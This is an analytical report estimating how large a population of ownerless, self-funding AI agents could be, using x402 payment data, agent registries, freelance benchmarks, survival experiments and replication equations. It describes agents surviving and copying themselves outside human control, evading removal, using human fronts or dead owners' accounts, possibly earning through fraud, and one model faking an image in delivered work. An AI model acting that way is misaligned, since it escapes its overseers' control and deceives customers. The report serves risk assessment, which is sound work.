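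In November 2025 three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, then stopped within the same two seconds. An operator called lnpay gave small sums to 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's collecting address. That address returned 98% of the $415,765 it received to the original funder, so the exercise cost the operator less than $7,000. Traffic like this is cheap because facilitators cover the network fees, and it can raise a service's place in public rankings, which order services by number of transactions.

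Ling and colleagues conclude that independent commerce on Base was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that demonstrably reached an identifiable service from outside that service's cluster, and the upper figure counts everything they could not prove fictitious. The lower figure is close to the $154,000 that passes Hodge's strict test, even though Ling and colleagues sorted payments mainly by where the money went and Hodge by how the buyer behaved.

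However, a cluster of linked wallets need not have a person controlling it. An ownerless agent that funded its own copies and collected their earnings would look much like lnpay, so a filter that removes self-payment as fake commerce would discard it.

The figures also depend on the period covered, because speculation drove much of the early activity. Galaxy Research attributes a spike in late October 2025 to people using x402 to create and buy memecoins, tokens that people trade mainly as a joke or a gamble. Payments then rose much further, but distinct payers on Base fell from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January, while payments per payer rose from 23 to 832. The largest sustained fall in volume began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging a fee.

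The number of payments has since recovered, but their total value seems to have hardly changed. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million transfers in the week of 17 August, the most in any week of 2026, against fewer than a million a week in March. They were worth $367,950. Armani put daily volume in March at $30,000–50,000, or $210,000–350,000 a week, though the two sources may not count in quite the same way. Two repeating flows made up 83% of all the payments Bitquery attributes to agents. One is the Base wallet with 13.2 million payments, and the other is a loop on Polygon that made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent in August.

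### Registries and active wallets

Registrations have grown much faster than spending. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a public dashboard, showed 1.68 million ERC-8004 registrations in late October 2026. Xiong and colleagues had found 173,473 on three blockchains in May. Wider coverage may explain some of the difference. The quality of the entries has not obviously improved, since only 12% had a readable file describing the agent.

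Most registrations that start without a link to a description never get one. Xiong and colleagues found that 53% of registrations on Ethereum and 37% on Base never received a link, and that owners who added one later nearly always did so within a day. Among agents with a usable description, 77% use one of fifty texts, and most agents on BNB Smart Chain use one of two templates that advertise trading.

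Wallet activity is a better sign that something is running. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) started from the 20,922 registered identities that, on 3 August 2026, published services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. These identities were linked to only 605 wallets, of which 445 were active and had made 87,359 successful transactions in total. ASPERN worked in the other direction, from payments to identities. Of the 39,843 paying addresses in its data, it could match 584 (1.5%) to a named agent. Nearly half of all the paying addresses had paid only once.

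The revenue figures recorded in ERC-8004 agent registries are no use as income data. Anyone who leaves feedback on an agent can enter one, and feedback on Base costs a fraction of a cent to submit and needs no proof of a transaction. Xiong and colleagues found 730 entries on Base with a revenue label and a value above 100, but 91% of the reviewers there showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts.

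The registry also doesn't establish who owns what. Hodge notes that declaring ownership is voluntary, that nobody verifies the declarations, and that most participants don't make one.

### Agent tokens and Truth Terminal

Token valuations are far larger than payment totals. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) valued the token of Virtuals, a platform for launching and selling agents, at $500–800 million in May 2026, and that of Olas, a smaller agent network, at $10 million. These figures count every existing token at the latest price. That value belongs to the tokens' holders, and an agent owns only what is in its own wallet. Trade between agents is also much smaller than the token values suggest, with ASPERN counting $1.0 million settled between agents in total.

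Software also manages a lot of money that belongs to other people. ASPERN tracks vaults, which are pools of deposits on a blockchain that a manager or a program invests. It found signs of automated trading in 344 vaults holding $4.49 billion, although none of them was declared to be run by software. Another 2,266 vaults, which were declared to be run by software or were on a venue built for such vaults, held $927,400. In both groups, the depositors have a claim on the money, so it is not ownerless capital.

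Truth Terminal, the most famous agent with a wallet, also had a human principal. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created the chatbot, and in 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. The chatbot then promoted a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, whose total market value briefly passed $1 billion. Traders sent the chatbot some of the coins, and it became known as an AI millionaire. But Ayrey controlled the wallet and could direct the agent throughout, so its fortune should not count as ownerless capital.

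### The ownerless share today

Most of the agents that pay through x402 also seem to have owners. Grigera Naón says that a developer usually puts stablecoins in a wallet and the agent spends them on a task. Around 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. This suggests that somebody keeps topping them up, but it isn't conclusive, since an agent that earned its own money would also receive deposits. However, the typical new wallet makes its first payment within 18 minutes of its first deposit, which looks more like a developer starting a job than an agent spending money it had saved.

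Ling and colleagues also measured how much each frequent payer's activity varied over 24 hours, on a scale where 0 means a constant rate. The median was 0.79 for payers of services in Coinbase's public catalogue and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious category. So the buyers most likely to be genuine have a strong daily rhythm, probably because people start their tasks during waking hours. An ownerless agent would have little reason to follow a daily rhythm unless its customers did.

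Agents with and without owners could make the same purchases. According to FintecDaily, inference is the largest category, followed by data and search. A self-funding agent would need all of these, but so does an agent doing research for its owner. Wu describes cases where ownership is harder to establish because anonymous developers release agents on decentralised infrastructure, but an anonymous developer can still be a principal. None of these studies identifies any payer as ownerless, so the lower bound on ownerless activity from this evidence is zero.

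Assuming that every payer in a category is ownerless gives an upper bound. The table below converts Hodge's totals to yearly rates and compares them with world output of about $120 trillion a year.

| If all of this were ownerless | Dollars a year | Fraction of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that pass the strict test | $115,000 | 1 part in 1 billion |
| Payments that pass the permissive test | $1.4 million | 1 part in 83 million |
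| All screened commerce | $19 million | 1 part in 6 million |
| All x402 payments | $40 million | 1 part in 3 million |

These are gross payments, which overstate value added because of double counting. The last row also includes all the money that wallets sent to themselves. A more realistic guess, though no measurement supports it, is that one in a hundred of the payers that pass the permissive test is ownerless. That would mean about $14,000 a year, or one part in 8 billion.

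These amounts remain small next to the AI industry's revenue. The largest AI developers each take in tens of billions of dollars a year. Against a benchmark of $50 billion, all x402 payments come to 0.08%, and those that pass the permissive test come to 0.003%. Agents are a negligible part even of the stablecoin economy. Armani puts its total on-chain volume at $33 trillion, over 600,000 times the value of all x402 payments.

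Payments also give a rough upper limit on agents' share of compute. If agents had spent the whole $40 million a year on renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, they could have kept about 2,300 running. That is about 0.01% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the world. The figure would be lower with a higher rental price, or without the large part of the money that only moved between wallets with the same owner. Agents' share of compute could be several hundred times their share of economic activity and still be tiny.

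Capital is harder to bound, because none of these studies adds up what agents' wallets contain. On the unrealistic assumption that ownerless agents held every Virtuals and Olas token, their holdings would be worth $810 million on paper at the top of Wu's price range. That is about one part in 600,000 of the world's roughly $500 trillion in wealth, and selling the tokens would raise much less. Ownerless agents' actual holdings are probably smaller by several orders of magnitude.

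An agent can also be a seller, and one without an owner would have to earn money. According to Bitquery, 54,383 addresses received a payment on Base in August, and the median one collected $2.50. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything in August, but of the 95 that had taken at least 1,000 payments in July, 97% still received payments in August. So at most a few hundred sellers on Base have the steady business that a self-funding agent would need, and ordinary companies presumably run many of those.

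### What the data miss

All these bounds apply only to payments analysts can see. The totals from Hodge and from Ling and colleagues depend on lists of known facilitators, but Galaxy Research points out that an agent with its own wallet can pay a server directly. An ownerless agent might prefer this because a facilitator is one more company that could refuse its business. The second version of x402, released in December 2025, also hides some activity by allowing prepaid access and reusable sessions, so one visible payment may cover many purchases.

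Card payments are a larger gap in the data. Visa distinguishes small payments between programs from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as flights, which mostly go through existing card networks. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe have all built systems for this second kind of purchase, which leaves no trace on a blockchain. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the payments company Tempo launched in March 2026, accepts both cards and stablecoins, but Dune's *Agentic Payments* dataset covers only the payments that settle on Tempo's blockchain. The total for agents' spending may therefore be far too low. The total for ownerless agents is probably less affected, because the holder of a card is normally a person or company.

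That reasoning fails when the holder is only a front. A person might open a bank account for an agent for a fee, or an agent might keep using the account of someone who has died. The bank's records, and any statistics based on them, would show the money as belonging to a human customer. Earnings outside these payment systems are equally hard to find. An agent could do freelance work under an invented name, sell advertising on a website, or trade tokens on an exchange. Trading profits would appear on a blockchain but not in x402 data. This omission is important because two thirds of the ERC-8004 agents with usable descriptions advertise trading.

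Illicit income is the hardest to bound. An agent that supported itself through fraud, extortion or stolen keys would have strong reason to avoid registries and known facilitators, and investigators who found the proceeds would normally look for a person behind them. Hodge adds that agent payments tend to be too small to trigger alerts in financial monitoring systems, though their number is far above what those systems treat as normal for a human customer.

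The hidden part would have to be very large to change the order of magnitude. To produce even 0.01% of world output, ownerless agents would have to add $12 billion of value a year, about 300 times the yearly value of all x402 payments.

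## Whether an agent can earn the cost of its own computing

An agent with no owner has nobody to top up its wallet, so it lasts only as long as its savings unless it can earn what it spends. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition as

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

where *E*[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the *C* terms are its costs over the same period. The condition concerns averages, so an agent can satisfy it and still run out of money in a bad month.

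| Cost | What it covers | Rough price in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Running the model | $1 an hour for a cheap model, $35 an hour for one of the best |
| Tools | Data, search and other paid services | 26 cents for an average x402 payment |
| Cloud | A server and storage, or chips for an agent that runs its own model | A few dollars a week for a small server, or $336 a week for an H100 at $2 an hour |
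| Transactions | Fees for moving digital money | Often less than a cent |
| Retries | Computing wasted on failed attempts | Depends on how often the agent fails |

Inference and cloud costs partly replace each other. An agent that buys inference from a supplier needs only a small server for its own program, while one that runs an open-weight model itself has to rent the chips. Retries multiply the other costs. If each attempt at a job succeeds with probability *s* and the agent can keep trying, it needs 1/*s* attempts on average, so a 50% success rate doubles the bill and a 10% rate multiplies it by ten.

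### The price of inference

Suppliers charge for inference by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models in late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Those prices are 20% lower than its predecessor's and twice those of Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most work (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

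An agent usually sends its whole working history to the model at every step. Suppliers will store the part that hasn't changed, and Franzen lists a price of 20 cents per million tokens for reading it back, a fortieth of the normal input price. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens that makes 100 calls would pay $80 for input without this discount and about $3 with it. But the stored copy expires after five minutes or an hour, so an agent that waits for customers between steps will often pay for its history again.

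The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a job. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real software project. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task on this test at its "high" effort setting. Opus 5.5 averaged $12.82 at its maximum setting for nearly the same score, even though its tokens cost half as much. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 averaged $44.70 and scored lower than it did one setting down. An agent paying its own bills could therefore raise its costs more than sixfold by choosing the wrong setting.

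The best figure for the hourly cost of a top model is about $35, based on tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on those tests. The tasks are hard, and routine work would probably cost less. At the low end, the Chinese developer MiniMax, cited by Qu and colleagues, reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations.

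### A week on one dollar an hour

At $1 an hour, running an agent continuously costs $168 a week. Qu and colleagues also cite a LinkedIn post by Luis Benavides about an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. Combining the two figures gives a weekly surplus of about $32.

| What happens that week | Revenue | Costs | Result |
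|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | $200 | $168 | +$32 |
| Retries add 20% to costs | $200 | $202 | −$2 |
| The platform suspends the account | $0 | $168 | −$168 |
| The agent uses a model at $35 an hour | $200 | $5,880 | −$5,680 |

The agent would need more than five good weeks to make up for one failed week, so it would lose money in the long run if more than 16% of its weeks failed. With $500 in savings, it could not quite pay for three failed weeks in a row.

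These numbers come from different systems, and people are more likely to post about a good week than an ordinary one. Benavides also built the agent, so it had a principal, and it probably could not have opened its own account with the blogging platform. Selling through x402 would avoid the need for an account, but at 26 cents a payment the agent would have to make about 650 sales a week.

But the $168 figure is for an agent that works around the clock. One that shut down between jobs and ran for 40 hours a week would need only $40. Qu and colleagues make a similar point in answer to sceptics, that an agent only has to be profitable in some narrow kind of work or during some periods. This makes it much easier for an agent to cover its costs, though it still has to notice when its kind of work stops being profitable.

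### Freelance work

Much better evidence on earnings comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. Its 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and include 3D models, architectural plans, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The median project cost $200 and took the professional 11.5 hours, while a few large projects raise the average price to $632.60.

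When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Any claim that agents can't do freelance work is badly out of date if it relies on the 2025 paper.

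A rough way to tell whether an agent would make money is to multiply its success rate by the price of a project and compare the result with the most that the testers let it spend. The table assumes that Fable 5.2 had the same $150 spending limit as Fable 5.

| Agent | Projects accepted | Spending limit | Expected revenue, $200 project | Expected revenue, $632.60 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $5 | $16 |
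| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 6.3% | $50 | $13 | $40 |
| Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $53 |
| Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $100 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | $150 | $83 | $261 |

At the average project price of $632.60, Opus 4.8 roughly breaks even and Fable 5.2 makes a healthy profit, but all the agents lose money on a $200 project. To break even, an agent that spends $150 on each attempt would have to succeed 75% of the time at $200, but only 24% of the time at $632.60.

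Actual margins would be somewhat better than this, because the Center for AI Safety set the spending limits high enough that most projects would finish below them. The calculation also assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That may be roughly right, since their success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer.

Luck matters too when an agent has little money. The chance that its first five projects all fail is 7% at a success rate of 41.3%, and 42% at a success rate of 15.8%. Five failures could cost $750, which could bankrupt an agent operating alone but would hardly affect a company running a thousand agents.

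The index leaves out parts of a freelancer's work, including winning the job and communicating with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but warn that its tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do a whole job.

Agents are also poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each piece of work and decided whether a client would accept it. The judge passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human reviewers passed 8.3%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 17.9% and 6.3%. On one architectural job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't support. A firm can have an employee check the work before delivery. An ownerless agent would send more of its failures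 to customers, who would ask for refunds and leave bad reviews.

Work inside an organisation shows a similar gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An employer can add the missing third of a report and still save time, but a customer who hired an agent to write the whole report may refuse to pay.

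### Running a business

An agent could also sell its own products instead of working for clients. In Anthropic's Project Vend in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. It sold some goods below cost and let people talk it into discounts. A later phase with newer models did better. Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, has a model run a vending machine business, starting with $500. In the original 2025 tests, the best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it misunderstood a delivery or forgot an order and never recovered. The simulated business paid a fee of $2 a day, far less than the $24 a day that even a cheap agent would cost at $1 an hour.

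Those models were much weaker than current ones. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that the model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before launch, partly because he feared the business would charge customers for a poor product.

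Fable 5.2 estimated its own chance of success at 20–40%. If success brings in $20,000 a year and failure brings in nothing, the expected income is $77–154 a week. That is less than the $168 a week it costs to run a cheap model continuously, and Fable 5.2 costs more. Mollick suspects that a few hours of human work a week would make the business realistic. An ownerless agent could hire someone for those hours, and Qu and colleagues point to RentAHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks. But three hours a week at $20 an hour would cost $60, about twice the weekly surplus in the blogging example.

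### Agents that had to pay to stay alive

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) describes groups of six AI agents that had to earn energy to keep running. Each agent started with 38 units, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and shut down permanently when it reached zero. The agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, three of which were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

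Across the 12 main runs, the agents earned 944 units. They were alive for a combined 791 days and made 18,349 model calls, which cost about 3,840 units, so they earned only about a quarter of what they spent. They lived mostly on their starting energy and lasted an average of 11 days out of a possible 25. The available work could have more than covered their costs, since the three puzzles were worth 70 units a day and six agents together spent about 29. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles, at an average reward of 15 units, which means nearly all were the easiest kind.

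The energy prices are made up, so the shortfall cannot be converted into dollars. In four further runs, Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive, and every agent still died. Runs with the instruction had not gone much better, which suggests that the agents lacked the ability to survive and that telling them to stay alive did little to help.

Spore.fun has tried something similar with real money since 2024. Its agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, create tokens to pay their running costs, and breed successors. Hu and Fangting cite a study of the project that recorded both survival and extinction under market pressure, and agents that exploited their platforms' quirks. Qu and colleagues consider such projects fragile because most depend on a single source of income, usually memecoins, and platforms can change their rules.

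Survival on Spore.fun would not show that an agent meets the break-even condition, because selling a new token is closer to raising money from investors than to earning it from customers. An agent that raised $10,000 this way could pay $168 a week for more than a year without selling anything useful. It could then issue another token, but buyers who had lost money on the last one might not come back. To show that it meets the condition, an agent would need income that continues after buyers lose interest in its token.

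Trading is the other common plan. Qu and colleagues list several studies of AI agents that trade stocks and cryptocurrency, and developers have built tools for agents to bet on prediction markets. Whether trading can support an agent depends largely on how much money it starts with. To cover running costs of $168 a week, or $8,736 a year, an agent with $1 million would need an annual return of less than 1%, and one with $100,000 would need 9%. An agent with $10,000 would need 87%, so it would have to be among the best traders in the world. It would also be competing with trading firms that have faster connections and better data.

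### Cheaper inference helps rivals too

People who expect many self-funding agents usually point to the falling price of inference. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. An agent that earns almost enough to cover the cost of its computing at $1 an hour should easily cover it at 10 cents.

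Cheaper inference would widen an agent's profit margin if customers kept paying the same prices. Suppose an agent sells a market report for $10 and spends $8 on inference to write it. If inference became ten times cheaper, the report would cost 80 cents to write, and the agent would make $9.20 on each sale at the old price. But its rivals' costs would fall too, and they could undercut each other until the price was not far above 80 cents. If it settled at $1, the agent would make 20 cents a report instead of $2, which is the same 20% margin as before.

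So cheaper inference may do little to improve the ratio of revenue to cost, but it makes other costs more important. A server, a data subscription or a person paid to sign forms costs the same as before, and the agent now has to sell ten times as many reports to pay for it. Customers who already subscribe to an AI model can also ask it for the report instead of hiring the agent.

Qu and colleagues expect self-funded agents to push down pay for standardised digital work, because they can work continuously and copy themselves cheaply. They present this as a harm to human freelancers, but it would also reduce the agents' own income. Income from blog posts sold at 10 cents each looks especially vulnerable, since anyone can copy the method in an afternoon.

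Several things slow this process. Lower prices create demand for work that nobody would have bought before, and the first agent to spot a new niche may have it to itself for a while. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks, which leaves room for agents running cheaper models. Not all freelance work is losing value, either. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Those projects probably involve more client contact, though, which makes them harder for an agent working alone.

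Spending per job may be rising at the top of the market, even though any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Testers on the Remote Labor Index first allowed agents $30 per project, then $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. They also had a second agent criticise each piece of work so that the first could revise it, which let a larger budget buy better results. An agent competing for the best-paid jobs has to keep up with this spending, while one that stays with cheap models competes with everybody who can afford $1 an hour.

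Competition therefore makes self-funding harder than the price trend suggests, but doesn't rule it out. In a crowded market, an agent survives if its cost per accepted job is no higher than that of the least efficient rival still in business. Its costs relative to those of owned agents therefore matter more than their absolute level.

### What an agent gains and loses without an owner

An ownerless agent keeps its surplus. It can also keep working at zero profit, when an owner seeking a return would shut it down and invest the money elsewhere. This lets it charge slightly less than an owned agent with the same costs. The advantage is small because competition has already removed most of the profit an owner would have taken. In the blogging example, the agent saves at most $32 a week by not paying an owner.

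An owner also provides money when things go wrong. A company can run an agent at a loss for a year to win customers or wait for a better model, but an ownerless agent has to cover its losses from savings. It might borrow or get help from other agents. Zhang and Shang found that agents sometimes gave each other money. In the main runs, 34 transfers went to agents that could not have paid the next day's charge. Of these, 32 gave the recipient enough to pay it, and 30 recipients were still running afterwards. Such transfers might therefore get an agent through a bad day, but they would not help much if all the agents lost money at the same time, as agents running the same model in the same market probably would.

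Customers and platforms also make it harder for an agent to earn money. A buyer who can't sue anyone is likely to offer less or hold back payment until the work is done, and freelance marketplaces generally want to know who is behind an account. An agent could hire a person to lend their name, but that person would expect a fee and might take the earnings. Reputation is easier, since an agent can build up good reviews under a pseudonym, though it loses them if the platform closes the account.

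Owned agents often get cheaper computing as well. A person can use Fable 5.2 for a flat fee through Anthropic's paid subscription plans, but an agent that pays by the token gets no such deal. An agent that wants computing no company can cut off may pay even more, though how much more is unclear. Allen and colleagues say that developers of decentralised AI have focused on showing that it works and still need to compare its costs properly with those of ordinary suppliers.

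Having no owner could be an advantage in crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue might find that spam, phishing or other illicit work pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. A fraudulent agent does not need a good reputation or an enforceable contract, and without an owner, police would have nobody to arrest. If honest work barely pays, a disproportionate share of the agents that survive without owners could be criminals. Well-trained models would refuse much of this work, so the effect depends on which models the agents use.

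### Access to good models

An ownerless agent can sometimes buy access to closed models. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API, which resell model access and accept cryptocurrency. But developers restrict some of their models' most valuable abilities. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that limit its use in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers the same model with looser limits, as Mythos 5.2, to organisations that apply and pass a check. An agent with no organisation behind it could not apply honestly, so it would miss out on some of the best-paid technical work.

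Open-weight models avoid these restrictions but trail the best closed models. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months, so an agent using a model four months behind might complete fewer than half as many projects as one using the best model. This estimate is inferred from closed models because the index's leaderboard lists no open-weight ones.

Lower costs can make up for some of the lag. The index gives an agent up to 24 hours for a project, which would cost $24 at $1 an hour. With a success rate of 15.8%, the agent would earn an average of $32 from a $200 project, for a profit of about $8. Fable 5.2 would lose an average of $67 on the same project if it spent its full $150 limit. If the lag were longer and the agent succeeded only 4.2% of the time, as the leading model did before July, it would earn an average of $8 and lose $16 after costs.

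The time customers spend checking work weakens the case for the cheap model. With its 15.8% success rate, a customer would check more than six pieces of work on average for each one worth accepting, compared with between two and three for the better model at 41.3%. Once each check costs the customer more than about $54, the better model has the lower total cost of computing and checking. An agent with an open-weight model is therefore much better suited to work that a customer can check in seconds than to architecture or video.

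### How many would break even

Nobody has measured what proportion of agents would support themselves after losing their owners, but it probably depends on how they became ownerless. An agent that had been earning a profit for someone who then died has already shown that it can cover its costs, and it no longer has to hand over the surplus. Experimental agents released with a little money and an instruction to survive have no such record, and most would probably stop running within months. A guess for late 2026 is that 1% to 10% of newly ownerless agents could cover their costs for a year from sales alone. The upper end of that range could rise quickly if open-weight models reach Fable 5.2's success rate at a few dollars a project before the price of the work falls to match.

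## How many ownerless agents there could be

If only 1% to 10% of newly ownerless agents can support themselves, the size of the population depends heavily on how fast those few copy themselves and how quickly they disappear. The population equation given earlier also works month by month:

change in *N* = *pE* + (*g* − *r*)*N*

Here *E* is the number of new entrants a month, *p* is the proportion of them that break even, and *g* and *r* are the monthly copying and removal rates.

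### New agents and copies

People are already releasing agents that could enter this population. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* describes Automaton, an open-source agent from Conway Research that is meant to earn its own running costs, improve itself and make copies, and that stops when it can't pay. In February 2026 its creator, Sigil Wen, said that thousands of automatons were already contacting GitHub, which hosts the code, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). That is Wen's own figure, and a program can contact GitHub to check for updates without having earned anything. A person probably started most of these automatons and may still control them. But if 5,000 had lost their owners, the 1–10% range would mean that 50 to 500 could cover their running costs.

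Qu and colleagues assume that an agent makes a copy once its savings exceed a "replication budget", so the copying rate *g* is the average monthly surplus divided by that budget. Most of the budget is a reserve to get the copy through bad weeks, since sending the files costs almost nothing. Suppose the budget is $500, about three weeks of running costs for an agent on a cheap model. The blogging agent from the previous section made $32 in a good week and lost $168 in a failed one. With a removal rate of 5% a month, its descendants would do as follows.

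| Weeks that fail | Average surplus per week | Copies per agent per month | Net growth per month | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $32 | 0.28 | +23% | Doubles in 3.4 months |
| 10% | $12 | 0.10 | +5.4% | Doubles in 13 months |
| 16% | $0 | 0 | −5% | Halves in 13.5 months |

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g* − *r*). Qu and colleagues describe the condition for growth, *g* > *r*, as a race between new copies starting and others taking them down. The table shows that the margin is narrow, since a population grows if its agents fail one week in ten but shrinks if they fail one week in six.

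A population with *g* below *r* can still persist because new agents keep arriving. It settles at *pE* ÷ (*r* − *g*). If 1,000 agents a month lose their owners and 5% of them break even, 50 join the population each month. With a copying rate of 7% and a removal rate of 12%, the population levels off at 1,000. With a copying rate of 11%, it would level off at 5,000, and past 12% it would have no limit under this equation. Near the threshold, a small error in either rate could therefore make a forecast wrong by a factor of five.

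Average rates are also misleading if agents differ. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay about agents like the open-source OpenClaw, argues that agents which are better at spreading will come to dominate, because copies inherit their parent's files with small changes. Suppose 9,900 agents belong to lineages shrinking by 5% a month and 100 belong to lineages growing by 10% a month. After two years the total has fallen from 10,000 to about 3,900, so the population appears to be failing. After four years the total is about 10,500, and 92% of the agents descend from the original 100.

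That calculation assumes the growing lineages keep growing at the same rate, which is doubtful. The forum story *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* follows a family of agents that compete for jobs. Agent F starts bidding below the market rate, wins more work and passes the strategy on to its descendants. Agent G bids on jobs that are too hard, doesn't get paid and runs out of money. But if all of Agent F's descendants bid low, they soon undercut each other, and the surplus they use to pay for copies shrinks.

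### Three ceilings

Copying stops when the average agent no longer has a surplus, or when there is no more computing to rent or work to do. The number of ownerless agents therefore can't stay above the lowest of three ceilings:

- revenue open to ownerless agents ÷ yearly cost per agent
- compute they can rent ÷ compute per agent
- hours of work that customers would buy from them ÷ hours of work per agent

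The population would usually level off below its ceiling, *K*. If there are no new entrants and the copying rate falls linearly from *g* to zero as the population rises to *K*, growth stops at *K*(1 − *r*/*g*), where *r* is the removal rate. With an initial copying rate of 10% a month and a removal rate of 5% a month, the population levels off at half of *K*.

Compute is the best documented of the three. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 12–16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, because new chips take months to install. It suggests growth of two to three times in 2026, which would mean 24–48 million running by the end of the year. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, had predicted a stock of 18 million at the end of 2025, which was close, and 40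 million a year later.

An agent with a wallet can't access most of this compute. Five large cloud and internet companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They do rent out chips, but price and revenue data are clearer for neoclouds, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts neocloud revenue at $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and projects growth of 58% a year. A one-year H100 rental cost about $2.65 an hour in May 2026, up from $1.95 a year earlier, according to an index cited in Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Dividing the quarterly revenue by the cost of renting an H100 for a quarter at $2.65 an hour gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 million after a year of 58% growth. This estimate is rough because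 neoclouds also sell other services and newer chips are cheaper for the same performance.

Large customers also take most of what neoclouds have. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI. Small buyers were already struggling by then. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a single newer chip on Amazon's cloud, and large neoclouds no longer selling single servers. The three cases below assume that ownerless agents could rent 1%, 5% or 20% of the 2.5 million.

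Each agent running continuously probably needs about half an H100. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that an eight-chip server can run 15 agents, each producing 100 tokens a second, or 0.53 chips per agent. A cheap model at $1 an hour also costs the same as half an H100 at $2 an hour. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates half an H100-hour for each hour of expert human work, on tasks models can already do. This matches 01.me's figure partly by luck, because Milkweed counts the hours of human work an agent replaces and 01.me counts the hours the agent runs.

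Revenue is much more uncertain. The low case is $1.4 million a year, which assumes that ownerless agents receive all the x402 payments that pass Hodge's permissive test. The middle case is $100 million a year, two and a half times all x402 payments, to allow for freelance work, trading and crime that don't appear in those data. That is still less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day, based on the quarterly total of nearly $10 billion in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The high case is $4.5 billion, or 5% of the $90 billion a year that 01.me estimates AI providers were earning in early 2026.

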